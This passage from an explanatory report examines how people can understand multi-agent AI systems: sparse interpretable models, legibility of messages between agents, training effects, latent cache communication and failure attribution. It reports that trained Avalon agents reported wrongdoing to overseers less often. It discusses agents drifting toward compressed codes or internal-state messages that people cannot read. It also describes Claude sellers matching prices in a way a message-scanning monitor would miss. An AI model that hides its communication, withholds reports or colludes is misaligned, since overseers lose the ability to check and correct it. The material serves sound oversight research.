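Other researchers train models whose weights are easier to understand from the start. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained with most of their weights forced to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand. Each neuron then has only a few connections to trace. For each of 20 simple Python tasks, the researchers found the smallest circuit, or set of parts, that could do it. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

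One circuit, with 12 parts and 9 connections, closes a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One neuron detects a quotation mark, another detects whether it is single or double, and a later layer copies that information to the end of the string. The model could still do the tasks when the researchers disabled everything except the circuits, but it performed far worse when they disabled only the circuits.

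Another circuit determines whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It averages a signal for open brackets over the text so far. The researchers predicted from this that the model would fail on long lists, because the extra items dilute the average. It did, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A developer with only the model's outputs could have found this failure by trial and error, but wouldn't have known to test long lists.

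The researchers spent about a day on each of the three circuits they studied closely. They thought sparse models were too inefficient to ever match frontier models, and they had so far struggled to keep sparse models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also had preliminary results from training sparse models to imitate existing ordinary ones.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked how many individual weights people could explain in weight-sparse transformers. They removed one weight, recorded where the model's predictions changed, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tested the rule on new text. One weight, for example, mattered around words for speech such as "called" and "shouted".

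Suppose the model's average error is 2.000 and rises to 2.010 without the weight. Restoring the weight only where the rule applies lowers the error to 2.001, which recovers 0.9 of the increase. Restoring it only where the rule doesn't apply lowers the error to 2.008, which recovers 0.2. The score is the smaller of 0.9 and 1 − 0.2, which is 0.8. The minimum passing score is 0.75, so this rule passes if it applies to no more than half of the text. The limit is needed because a rule that always applied would recover the whole increase without explaining anything about the weight.

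| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up on new text |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on the same stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model | 0.4% |

The rules describe when a weight matters but not what it does, and the test covered only one type of layer. Even so, about 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable model had no reliable description. Single weights are probably the wrong unit to read in ordinary models, which is why most other methods look for features.

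Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, takes a different approach and changes the units themselves. Each layer first computes values A and B between 0 and 1, which represent whether some condition holds. It then combines them as

A × B (both conditions hold) and A × (1 − B) (A holds but B doesn't)

A unit is easy to interpret only if its values stay near 0 or 1, so Oskin added a penalty of v(1 − v), where v is the unit's value, to discourage values in between. This damaged the model, because many units settled on a constant. A unit that is 1 on a tenth of inputs and 0 on the rest gets no penalty, but neither does a unit that is always 0, which is useless but easier to learn. Oskin fixed this by also requiring each unit's value to vary across inputs.

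In the finished model, 78% of these values in one type of layer and 50% in the other were clear detectors, meaning they switched decisively between on and off depending on the context. The model matched a conventional one in quality. But only about half of the detectors in the first type of layer corresponded to a category of words, so a unit may respond clearly to something that nobody can name. Gao and colleagues had to give up performance to get readable circuits. Oskin reports no such loss but measured something different, and finding a clear detector doesn't explain what the model does with it.

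### Messages and internals compared

The evidence on messages, written reasoning and internals can be set against four measures.

| Measure | Messages between components | One model's written reasoning | Activations and weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of behaviour covered | Everything the receiver got from the sender, but nothing inside either component | Mentions of a decisive hint in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the model (Young) | A satisfying account for about a quarter of prompts (Lindsey and colleagues); a reliable rule for 0.4% to 1.5% of weights in ordinary models (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim) |
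| Test by intervention | Edit the message; answers almost always follow if a program does the last step (Somov and colleagues) | Edit a step; answers followed 77% to 88% of the time in one small model (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane) | Suppress or swap features, remove weights, or edit a description; "mouse" replaced "rabbit" about half the time (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) |
| Labour per case | One rerun, which a program can repeat for thousands of cases | One rerun, plus a judgement on whether the text mentions a cause | One to two hours per graph and about a day per sparse circuit, less with automated descriptions |
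| What it reveals best | What the receiver knew, and where a value first went wrong | Doubts and plans that didn't reach the answer | Causes that the model never wrote down |

The percentages can't be compared directly because they have different denominators, as with 25% of prompts and 1.5% of weights. But messages take much less labour to interpret and are much easier to test by intervention. They also give more certainty, because a stored message is exactly what the receiver got, while a description of an activation is a hypothesis still to be tested.

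In the revenue pipeline, the messages between components show nearly every step, but when one general model does all the reasoning and calls a calculator, they show only the arithmetic. As components get larger, a reader depends more on written reasoning and internals. Better methods for reading internals would help most with large models, where a reader learns least from messages.

Access also limits what a reader can learn. A company that builds its system from rented models can store and edit every message but usually can't see the models' activations. Somov and colleagues used open-weight models partly because most commercial ones don't give researchers enough control over the reasoning. In the rigged-tool problem, any user with the full log could have compared the tool's 492 with Claude's 491 and noticed that Claude had ignored the tool. Finding out where 491 came from required access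 to Claude's activations, which Anthropic had.

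## What training does to messages between components

People can read the messages in most composite systems because each component learned to write from human text before anyone connected it to the others. Training the connected system on its final results could change how the components write. Drexler treated the services as opaque and the channels between them as readable, so his case depends on the channels staying readable after such training.

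A commenter on Shah's 2019 review gave the example of a service that converts language into lists of numbers for a text classifier, a keyboard autocorrector and a translator. Developers could train the shared service on the errors of all three, so that its lists suit those tools better. Shah predicted that the lists would become more specialised and harder for people to interpret. Drexler himself had suggested opaque messages and joint tuning as ways to integrate services, and Shah replied that malicious behaviour would also be harder to spot in such a system.

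Language models now mostly exchange text, which, unlike those lists, starts out readable. How readable it stays depends on which parts of the system developers train and what they reward.

### Training only the orchestrator

The lightest kind of optimisation changes only the prompts and keeps every model's weights fixed. Software such as DSPy, developed at Stanford, tries many wordings and worked examples in each component's prompt and keeps the ones that raise the final score. The components still write messages much as they did before.

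The search can still find a bad solution. If a developer scores the revenue pipeline only on the final percentage, the search could produce an instruction to express both figures as a percentage of the 2024 figure. This would give the false record (2024: 100, 2025: 114.8), which outcome supervision also permits. But the instruction would be in the prompt in plain English, so a developer who read it would know why the record looked wrong.

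Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, went further with Kimi K2.5, a general model with about a trillion weights that anyone can download. The Kimi Team (2026), in *Kimi K2.5*, describe training the model to direct a swarm of subagents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely:

1. The developers take fixed copies of earlier versions of the model to serve as subagents. They freeze these copies, so training never changes their weights.
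2. The orchestrator receives a task, along with tools for creating subagents and assigning them work. The tasks, such as searching many independent sources, are hard for one agent to finish within its limit on steps. The prompts never tell the orchestrator to divide them.
3. The subagents work at the same time and return their results. Training treats those results like a web page or a calculator's output, as something the orchestrator has observed.
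4. The score for the whole attempt changes only the orchestrator's weights.

The developers begin with small subagents, which are cheaper to run, and later switch to larger ones. The score has three parts:

r = λ₁ × r(parallel) + λ₂ × r(finish) + r(performance)

The reward has three parts. The first rewards creating subagents, because otherwise the orchestrator tends to end up doing everything itself. An orchestrator could exploit this by creating dozens of subagents with nothing useful to do, so the second part rewards subtasks that subagents complete. The last part measures whether the answer is good. The developers shrink λ₁ and λ₂, the weights on the first two parts, to zero during training, so by the end only the quality of the answer counts.

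The Kimi Team limits each attempt by its critical steps, meaning the steps that determine how long the attempt takes. Suppose the orchestrator uses one step to divide forty companies among four subagents, which take 20, 22, 25 and 21 steps, and one more step to assemble the table. The system has taken 90 steps in all, but the critical steps number

(1 + 25) + 1 = 27

because only the slowest subagent holds up the result. Using eight subagents wouldn't help if one awkward company still took 25 steps.

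The product can run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 tool calls on one task, according to Kimi's announcement. On broad searches, the swarm answered up to 4.5 times as fast as a single agent. It also raised the F1 score, which combines the share of wanted items a system finds with the share of its items that are right, from 72.8% to 79.0%. The speedup doesn't show how many tokens either design used.

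The Kimi Team gives two reasons for freezing the subagents. First, a score for the whole attempt doesn't show which agent was responsible for the result. If one of the four subagents misreads a figure and the table fails its check, training on the low score would push all four to change, although three made no mistake. Second, training everything at once tends to be unstable.

Freezing the subagents probably also keeps the messages legible, though neither reason for doing it has to do with legibility. The orchestrator can raise its score only by writing assignments that the frozen subagents, which learned from human text, already handle well. The subagents can't develop a shorthand for their findings, because training doesn't change how they write. The orchestrator might still learn phrases that work on these particular subagents but look odd to a person.

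Training can even add messages that people can read. *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (Chen, 2026) describes subagents that can ask the orchestrator for different tools or instructions partway through a task and then carry on. The training method traces each request back to the orchestrator's earlier decision and uses the request as feedback on that decision, alongside the final score. Small orchestrators trained this way succeeded 10.0% more often on average than those trained by existing methods. People can also read each request to see where an assignment fell short.

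### Training every agent at once

In November 2026 Zarov, Course and colleagues at the company General Reasoning dropped the freezing and trained a model with 120 billion weights to work as an organisation (*Avalon-M1*, 2026). A lead agent, which they call the CEO, can start up to eight specialists. The agents write to each other on a message board, store longer documents in a shared archive and can read one another's full logs. All run on the same weights and differ only in their contexts.

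Every agent also learns from the same score. In its simplest form, this kind of training changes the weights θ in proportion to

A × Σ ∇ log π(token | context)

The sum runs over every token that any agent wrote, and each term points in the direction that makes that token more likely. A is the advantage, or how much more reward the organisation earned than expected. If it earned 0.8 when 0.5 was expected, A is 0.3, and everything the agents wrote becomes slightly more likely, including the messages of a specialist whose work did not help. This ambiguity about which agents helped led the Kimi Team to freeze its subagents. But over many runs, useful messages appear more often in good runs than in bad ones, so on average they become more likely.

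With that signal, the average score on 16 benchmarks not used in training rose from 46.3% to 51.8% over 200 training steps. After training, the organisation with eight specialists beat the same model working alone on 12 of the 16, by 3.6 points on average. The same arrangement lowered the scores of two models without this training on 12 of 16 benchmarks each, which fits the mostly disappointing results from untrained teams. A single agent with as many tokens achieved about four fifths of the organisation's gain, so the clearest remaining benefit was speed. On a set of 12 benchmarks, organisations reached similar scores in about a third of the estimated time.

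The agents kept writing text that a person can follow. In one data science channel, they posted test scores for different models, ranked them on a leaderboard and shared useful variables on request. Training also made the organisations use more computation for communication. The share of runs in which one agent reviewed another's work rose from 40% to 67%. In software projects, the proportion of specialists in lead roles grew from about 1% to 11%, and information came to pass mainly through these leads. A person could follow a project by reading the leads' posts, but would then depend on the leads' summaries. Zarov and colleagues also include an appendix on "telegraphic reasoning", a phrase that suggests clipped notes in place of full sentences.

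Training had a clearer effect on whether the agents reported wrongdoing to people. Zarov and colleagues tested this in three scenarios where the agents could contact human overseers. At every stage of training, the agents almost always refused to take part in anything harmful, and at least 99% of those asked to sign a doctored safety report refused. But as training went on, they reported to people less often in two of the scenarios, an attempted takeover and a cyberattack. In the third, about whistleblowing, reporting fell and then recovered. The researchers call this insularity and suspect that it arose because nothing in training rewarded reports to outsiders, although they didn't test that explanation. In such a case, a person reading the message board could still find the evidence, but someone who relied on the agents to report it would be worse off than before training.

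The Avalon organisations worked against a clock, which penalises messages only when they cause delay. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), published by Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, gives a recipe that penalises length directly and costs about $50 to run. Four agents share one model with only 0.6 billion weights. Each holds some whole numbers between 1 and 99, and the team succeeds if any agent submits a correctly sorted list of everyone's numbers. The training reward is the team's success minus a penalty for each token the agents write.

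According to oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary, the success rate rose from 6.6% to 82.3% after 75 updates, while tokens per team fell by 37.4%, from about 13,000 to about 8,000. With eight attempts and a choice among the results, the untrained team reached only 37.5% and used about 103,000 tokens.

Some of the saving presumably comes from cutting repetition that nobody would miss. But the reward doesn't depend on whether people can understand the messages, and because the agents share weights, any convention one of them learns, the others learn too. An agent holding 91, 93 and 98 could save two digits by writing "91 2 5", where each number after the first is the difference from the one before. An outsider would read that as one high number and two low ones. Nobody has reported this code in the experiment, but it would earn a higher reward than the plain list as long as the other agents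 decoded it correctly.

### Epoch AI's forecast

In August 2025 Epoch AI predicted that developers would stop coordinating agents through elaborate prompts and train them to work together instead. It pointed to Claude's Research feature, where Anthropic had written out the subagents' roles and set how many to use for each kind of task. Epoch AI compared such instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase people added to prompts until better training made it unnecessary. It argued that a lead agent with the relevant information about a task would choose the number and type of subagents better than a developer writing rules beforehand. It thought major announcements of models trained to coordinate were quite possible within a year or two.

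The first part has come true faster than the second. Kimi K2.5 appeared within six months, with no predefined roles, and Avalon-M1 and Hugging Face's recipe followed in November 2026. Untrained models' losses in Avalon's organisation also support the idea that prompts alone are not enough. But people still write coordination by hand. Claude's protein design campaigns in August 2026 relied on a long prompt that people had written and revised. Folding subagents back into one loop, as Anthropic advised in October, avoids the coordination problem rather than solving it through training. Epoch AI's forecast window runs until August 2027.

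When an agent decides how to split a task, the code contains no fixed plan, so people have to read each run's assignments to find out which component did what. Those assignments are still text in every system described so far. *Agon*, a 2026 method that trains two or more language models by having them compete, also has the models communicate in text, but the paper names reasoning together "in latent space" as the next step.

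### Passing internal states instead of words

In latent communication, one model passes its internal numbers to another instead of text. Most recent methods pass the key-value cache. Each layer of a language model computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a later token, the layer compares it with the keys of earlier tokens to determine which are relevant, then mixes in their values. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the software stores them in the cache instead of recomputing them. The cache therefore holds what the model can use from everything it has read.

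When the extractor in the revenue pipeline sends a record as text, it has to turn its internal state into tokens one at a time. The writer model then reads those tokens and builds its own cache. Giving the writer the extractor's cache skips both steps. That cache can also keep some trace of what the record omits, such as the $31 million of revenue that came from a purchase, so the writer might mention the purchase even though no one planned for the cache to include it.

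Liu (2026) notes in the survey *Beyond Tokens* that a token carries at most about 17 bits, while the internal state behind it has a raw capacity of more than 40,000. This comparison overstates the cache's advantage, because much of that capacity has nothing to do with the task. A message of 200 tokens can also carry up to 3,400 bits, which is ample for two revenue figures and a note about a purchase.

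Two copies of the same model can read each other's caches directly. Different models need an adapter, a small trained network that translates. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *See What I See, Know What I Think*, built one that works as follows:

1. It strips out of the sender's keys the information about each token's position, which models encode in their own ways.
2. It pairs each layer of the receiver with a layer at a similar depth in the sender. With 28 layers in the receiver and 36 in the sender, layer 14 draws on layer 18.
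3. A small network converts each group of keys and values into the receiver's format, and an adjustable gate sets how strongly that group counts.
4. It adds the receiver's own position information, and the receiver uses the result as though it had read the text itself.

The adapter's training had two phases. In the first, both models read the same text and the adapter learned to convert the sender's cache into the receiver's. In the second, it learned to help the receiver produce good answers. The tests covered 36 combinations of six Qwen3 model pairings and six benchmarks. When only the sender received the question, this method beat both text messages and an earlier method, Cache-to-Cache, in 33 of the 36.

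Cache-to-Cache needs both models to read the same text, and its adapter takes up 956 megabytes for two models with 1.1 billion weights between them. *Latent Cache Flow* (Rossi, Raghunath and Wu, 2026) compresses keys and values together and keeps only the nine layers that mattered most, which reduces the adapter to 13 megabytes. With this adapter, the receiver got 31.3% of answers right across four sets of multiple-choice questions, compared with 29.1% using Cache-to-Cache and 23.6% on its own.

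A second version is for models that have read different text. Rossi and colleagues gave each model half of the paragraphs needed to answer a question and condensed the sender's whole cache into one summary. The receiver's answer exactly matched the correct one 25.3% of the time, compared with 20.5% for the best text messages. It started answering 8.5 times sooner and finished about five times sooner.

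Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, passed a different kind of state, the output of the sender's last layer at each token. They then trained a model to compress a whole message into as few as eight of these states, which made communication up to 24 times faster. In their tests, the receivers had to find and move objects in a simulated household. A receiver with 7 billion weights succeeded on 70.5% of familiar tasks when it received states, compared with 64.3% when it received a written plan. On mathematics problems, though, a model trained on written reasoning scored higher overall, at 38.4% against 36.9% for passing states.

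The speed gains look large partly because the models and messages are small. But large models are also slow to generate text one token at a time, and 100 subagents have many messages to write, so the incentive to communicate without text grows with the number of agents.

### Does the content of a cache matter?

A higher score doesn't show that the receiver used what the sender passed. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, tested this by swapping messages. For each question, they gave the receiver the cache the sender had built for an unrelated question and left everything else alone. With A for the receiver's accuracy, they calculated two gains:

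G = A(right message) − A(no message)

P = A(right message) − A(wrong message)

If the receiver relies on what the sender has computed, swapping the message should remove most of the gain, and P should be about as large as G.

| Method and test | G, in points | P, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Cache-to-Cache, general knowledge | 12.3 | −0.5 |
| Cache-to-Cache, harder science questions | 15.4 | 0.4 |
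| LatentMAS, an untrained method, harder science questions | 4.9 | 0.6 |
| Du and colleagues, household tasks | 8.3 | 9.1 |
| Wu and colleagues' own method, general knowledge | 40.6 | 41.6 |

The first three rows show a system that improves by up to 15 points while hardly using the content of the messages. Most of the gain from Cache-to-Cache seems to come from training the adapter, which adjusted the receiver in a way that helped whatever message arrived. When the sender grew from 0.6 to 8 billion weights, its own accuracy rose by 29.9 points, but the whole system's rose by only 3.5.

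The last two rows come from methods whose training included mismatched messages. Du and colleagues rewarded the receiver for responding differently to the right message and a wrong one. Wu and colleagues had the sender draft an answer and passed on the states it formed while drafting. A receiver with 0.5 billion weights then got 78.0% of the questions right, against 37.5% alone and 36.4% with the wrong messages. So caches can carry useful content between models. But a developer who looked only at the scores for Cache-to-Cache would have wrongly concluded that the models were exchanging knowledge, and could not have read the messages to find the mistake.

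The swap test is a coarse version of the edit test. Nobody knows which numbers in a cache stand for 473, so a tester can replace the whole message but can't change one figure in it and predict the new answer. A program meant to check the extractor's figures against the source would have no digits to compare.

Some of this might be recoverable. In Wu and colleagues' method, the sender's draft exists as text, and a developer could store it. But the receiver gets the states behind the draft, not the text, so the text may be accurate without being what the receiver used. The boxes that the driving system UniAD draws from its internal numbers have the same weakness. A better option may be to decode the message itself. Wu and colleagues first trained their adapter so that the receiver could write out a passage from the transmitted states alone, and they repeated this exercise throughout training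 to keep the states decodable. A person could ask for such a transcript at any time. Anthropic's method for describing activations in English might also work on a cache. In both cases, the reader would have only a hypothesis about what the message contains.

These experiments all used small models. The largest sender had 14 billion weights, and most models had 8 billion or fewer. Du and colleagues call their work a feasibility study. Two larger models, Avalon-M1 with 120 billion weights and Kimi K2.5 with about a trillion, use text between agents. No frontier product is publicly known to replace text between agents with internal states, though companies needn't disclose doing so. Many providers reuse a model's cache when the same text comes up again, but Liu treats that as a separate practice because it only saves computation and the text remains available.

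### What keeps messages in text

Text works between any two language models, whoever made them, while an adapter works for one sender and one receiver. A system of n different models in which any can write to any other needs

n × (n − 1)

adapters. Five models need 20, and replacing one of the five means training eight of them again. With text, a developer can put in a new model and start testing, whatever else the change may do to the system. Training an adapter also requires access to the internals of both models, so a business that combines rented models from several vendors has little choice but text.

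This protection is weakest for the most capable systems. A company that runs many identical copies of its own model has full access to the internals and needs no adapter. If it keeps its agents writing in words, that is more likely because its staff need to read the messages.

That need is considerable because developers find faults by reading logs. Liu considers debugging, safety review and auditing the decisive advantage of text. Zarov and colleagues could measure peer review and the division of labour in their organisations because the agents wrote their reviews and plans in English. If the agents had exchanged caches instead, the researchers would have had the scores but little idea of what the agents had learned to do. Liu describes the field as settling on a mixture, with text wherever people need to oversee the work and internal states for exchanges between closely linked agents. This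 mixture keeps text where somebody expected to inspect the messages, but unanticipated faults may lie elsewhere.

Developers can also reward readability directly. Wu and colleagues cite Optima, a method from 2025 that trains agents' messages for three things at once: success at the task, economy with tokens and readability. Adding a readability term to Hugging Face's reward would give

reward = success − λ × tokens + μ × readability

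and with a large enough μ, the code "91 2 5" would no longer pay. The cost is whatever performance the unreadable code would have bought. The prover-verifier experiments found that cost to be large when one model had to be both correct and checkable, and very small when a second model did the translating. Somebody also has to measure readability on millions of messages, which in practice means using another language model as the judge, and training can learn to satisfy a judge without helping a person. Even a message that a person finds perfectly clear may carry more to the receiving model than its words say.

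## Whether understanding the parts gives understanding of the whole

How much would developers know about a system if they kept every message in plain text, confirmed with edit tests that each message controls what the next component does, and tested every component separately?

Understanding the parts tells people a lot about the whole if the system is a short fixed pipeline like the revenue example. Limited inputs restrict the information each component can use, and a developer can trace a wrong answer to one component and replace that component without changing the others.

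Tests of the parts also put a limit on how often the whole can fail. Let εᵢ be the share of runs in which component i makes an error. Then

share of wrong answers ≤ ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ

If the retriever errs in 2% of runs, the extractor and the writer in 1% each, and the calculator never, the revenue pipeline gives a wrong answer in at most 4% of runs. This holds even if the errors aren't independent, because the worst case is that no two errors occur in the same run.

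The limit depends on the assumptions that components face the same kinds of input in testing as in the running system, and that the system gives the right answer whenever all its components work correctly. The second assumption already failed for the record that left out a company's $31 million purchase, where every component was accurate but the answer was misleading. Both assumptions can fail in larger systems.

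### How teams of agents fail

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues at Berkeley (2025) had six experts read records from seven agent frameworks and sorted the failures into a catalogue of 14 modes, which many later studies use. The team then used a language model to label a larger set of 1,642 records. The modes fall into three groups, and *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) matches each group to a place where someone could check the system.

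| Group | Examples | Where to check |
|---|---|---|
| System design | An agent disobeys its instructions, repeats a step or loses the conversation history | Each agent's task and role |
| Misalignment between agents | An agent doesn't ask about something ambiguous, drifts away from the task or ignores another agent's input | The handoffs |
| Task verification | An agent stops too early or approves a wrong result | The criteria for finished work |

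A developer who tests one agent by itself can't see whether it would ignore another agent's warning. Cemri and colleagues also tried redesigning systems to avoid such failures, and the best redesign gained 15.6%.

*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the catalogue to newer models. The failure mode that best separated failed runs from successful ones was approving a wrong result. It appeared in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Since half of that model's successful runs contained the same fault, finding a fault in a failed run's record doesn't establish that it caused the failure.

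### Naming the step that caused a failure

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, collected records of failures from 127 multi-agent systems, and experts marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The responsible step is the earliest one at which a correct action would have led the system to succeed. Zhang and colleagues then asked language models to identify the agent and the step. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

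Several groups improved on this. Chen, Wang and colleagues (*Seeing the Whole Elephant*, 2026) gave a model the complete records of 220 failed runs, the correct answers to the tasks and tools for searching the records. Jiang, Ran and colleagues (*ASCon*, 2026) trained a small model on about 3,200 labelled runs. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, 2026) asked newer general models to read runs from Zhang and colleagues' collection.

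| Test | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, best results of 2025 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Chen and colleagues, complete records | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Chen and colleagues, with the option of rerunning the system | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, familiar kinds of run | 81.0% | 63.3% |
| Jiang and colleagues, unfamiliar runs | 45.7% | 20.1% |
| Jiang and colleagues' model assisting DeepSeek-V4-Pro, unfamiliar runs | 67.4% | 43.5% |
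| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 on short runs (9 steps on average) | 66.7% | 50.8% |
| Zheng and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 on long runs (29 steps on average) | 82.1% | 35.7% |

Models have become much better at finding the faulty step in a run, but the best general models still miss it in about half of short runs and nearly two thirds of long ones. The long-run scores seem to come from only 28 runs, so a single run changes them by more than three points. Jiang and colleagues' model did far worse on systems it hadn't trained on, and a developer's new system would be one of those.

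*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has the highest scores for identifying the faulty step. Its method is a model trained to rank steps using the internal states of another model as it reads each run. It reached 84% on one of four benchmarks, and on Zhang and colleagues' longer runs it beat the strongest earlier method by 9.2 points. High scores can be misleading, however. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) points out that if the faulty step in a benchmark is usually the last one, a rule that always guesses the last step scores well without reading the run. It recommends reporting how far a method beats the best such rule.

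Finding the cause depends heavily on how much the developers log. When Chen and colleagues removed the inputs that each agent received and the description of the system, the model named the right step in 17% of cases instead of 30%. The cases Zhang and colleagues collected record only what the agents produced, and Chen and colleagues estimated that a developer couldn't reliably find the cause in at least 21% of them.

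Experts don't always agree on the cause of a failure either. In Chen and colleagues' study, experts' first independent labels had an agreement score of 0.72 for the agent at fault and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This is partly because blame depends on how "cause" is defined. Suppose the extractor in the revenue pipeline returns 437 instead of 473, and the check that should reject figures missing from the source lets it through. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the extractor is at fault, since a correct record would have given the right answer. Chen and colleagues would blame the check, because the run could still have recovered until the check failed. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that a failed run can have several valid causes and that methods should return all of them.

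The revenue pipeline is easy to debug because each step has a correct output that anyone can look up. In a long research task, a poor choice of search term may look reasonable until twenty steps later, and readable messages don't reveal which of several plausible choices mattered. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that a complete log can then become "a precise record attached to the wrong explanation".

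### A pipeline designed to assign blame

Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, studied a case where tracing an error to a component is almost mechanical. For each multiple-choice question, a planner proposed an answer, an executor worked on the question given the planner's answer, and a critic reviewed the result. Each returned one letter, which a program compared with the correct one.

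Barrak tested eight arrangements of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions about programming, logic and general exam subjects. A component made a repair if it changed a wrong answer into a right one, and did harm if it changed a right answer into a wrong one. When the final answer was wrong, the program attributed the error to the critic or the executor if either had done harm, and otherwise to the planner.

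The traced pipelines, which also passed on answers in a structured format, were up to 36 percentage points more accurate than simple chains of the same models. With Claude in all three roles, accuracy on the programming questions rose from 61.4% to 97.6%. The traced pipelines cost about two to three times as much as single models.

Tracing probably had little to do with that gain. Claude answered 53.5% of the programming questions correctly on its own and 96.1% as planner in the traced pipelines, before any other component had seen its work. The planner's instructions or answer format probably caused most of the improvement, and a single model could have used the same ones.

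Barrak's measurements of individual components also depended on their neighbours. As executor, Claude made repairs on 10.0% of questions and Gemini on 1.3%, and Barrak concluded that Claude was the better choice for that role. But these rates appear to be shares of all questions, not of the wrong answers that reached the executor. In one of Claude's three pipelines the planner was GPT-4o, which got 40% of the exam questions wrong and so left many errors to repair. Gemini never followed GPT-4o as executor, and in two of its three pipelines it checked its own earlier answer.

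Barrak recommended giving each role to the model that did best in it, with Gemini as planner, Claude as executor and GPT-4o as critic. The study includes that pipeline, so its results can be compared with Gemini working alone:

| Questions | Recommended pipeline | Gemini alone |
|---|---|---|
| General exams | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Programming | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| Logic | 83.8% | 84.5% |

Adding two components that had done well in their roles brought no improvement over the best one. The method also requires the correct answer in advance. Barrak acknowledges that a working system would need a substitute, such as tests or another model acting as a verifier.

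### Replacing one component

Developers have tried replacing components in working products, with mixed results. In October 2026 the news site VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports that 47% of respondents said their company had replaced the model in a production system during the past year while keeping the application around it. Among those:

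- 70% reported at least a few weeks of extra engineering on top of the change of model, and 36% reported more than a month.
- 13% said the swap took almost no effort.
- For 55%, the new model did at least as well as its predecessor. The remaining 45% had to rework the application after performance dropped, or went back to the original model.

Many companies can switch between text models by changing one line of code, but other components come to rely on model behavior that nobody documented. Suppose a company's 2024 report gives revenue of 600. Its 2025 report gives 693 and restates the 2024 figure as 630 after a change in accounting rules. The old extraction model happened to take both figures from the 2025 report, so calculated growth was (693 − 630) / 630, or 10.0%. A new model takes each year's figure from that year's report, and calculated growth becomes (693 − 600) / 600, or 15.5%.

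Both extractors copy real figures accurately, and both would pass a check that the figures appear in the source passages. The new one may score higher on a copying test. But the calculator's formula is right only if the two figures are comparable, and the old extractor met that condition by accident. With the new extractor, the system's answers have become misleading, although no component is broken.

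Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told VentureBeat that engineers tailor their software to the model they start with, and a new model may act differently. Box now tests models together with the surrounding code. PayPal found that tuning makes it even harder to switch models. Its engineers tuned a smaller model for a shopping agent, which improved accuracy but not enough, and they would have had to repeat the work for each new model. PayPal later reduced its use of tuning. In a system built from tuned narrow models, engineers would have to retune each component whenever they replaced its model.

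The survey is limited evidence about composite systems because it didn't cover which parts the engineers had to rework, or whether the application had one model or several. Some of the weeks probably went to testing, which a careful company would do anyway. A single model inside a large prompt can also be hard to replace. But the results show that a clear boundary around a model doesn't make the model interchangeable.

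### Components that come from elsewhere

Many companies buy their AI components from others, who built them from still other models and data. Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, contrast these components with Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when connected. AI components often combine more like "a blended soup". If one company trains a general model and another tunes it on records from two hospitals, nobody can separate out what each source contributed to the finished model, because different combinations of base model and data could have produced the same behaviour.

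That argument is about mixing through training. Components that only exchange text remain separate, and a developer can remove one. But each may itself be a product of such mixing, and two may derive from the same model without the developer knowing. Suppose tests find that an extractor misreads 5% of records and that a checker catches 80% of misreadings. Together they should let through misreadings in 1% of records. But if a supplier tuned both from the same base model, and the checker's tests used errors planted by people, the checker might miss nearly all the extractor's actual errors, and misreadings in almost 5% of records would get through.

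Control is also divided. A supplier's model update can break products that depend on the model, and the companies that make those products may be unable to undo the change. When agents with different owners and private memories work together, there may be nobody who has a complete record of the run. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures that arise only under those conditions and have no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' catalogue.

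### Behaviour that belongs to no component

*The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that accidents can come from interactions among controllers that each work as designed. Three experiments in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), in which several copies of Claude shared an environment, show how this can happen with AI agents.

In one experiment, three to eight agents sold goods in a market. They all paid the same wholesale price, and each had instructions to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still matched each other's prices to the penny, using only the public price board.

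A simple calculation shows how this can happen without any agreement. Suppose two sellers pay 10 for an item and both charge 15, and 100 buyers a round split evenly between them. Each seller earns 5 × 50 = 250 a round. A seller that cuts its price to 14 wins all the buyers once and earns 400, but if the rival then matches the cut, each earns 4 × 50 = 200 from then on. Over n rounds, the two choices bring in

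keeping the price: 250 × n

cutting the price: 400 + 200 × (n − 1)

so keeping the price pays better whenever the game lasts more than four rounds. Someone who reads one seller's log would find ordinary reasoning about profit, and a monitor that searches messages for talk of price fixing would find no messages. The high prices show up only when someone compares the sellers.

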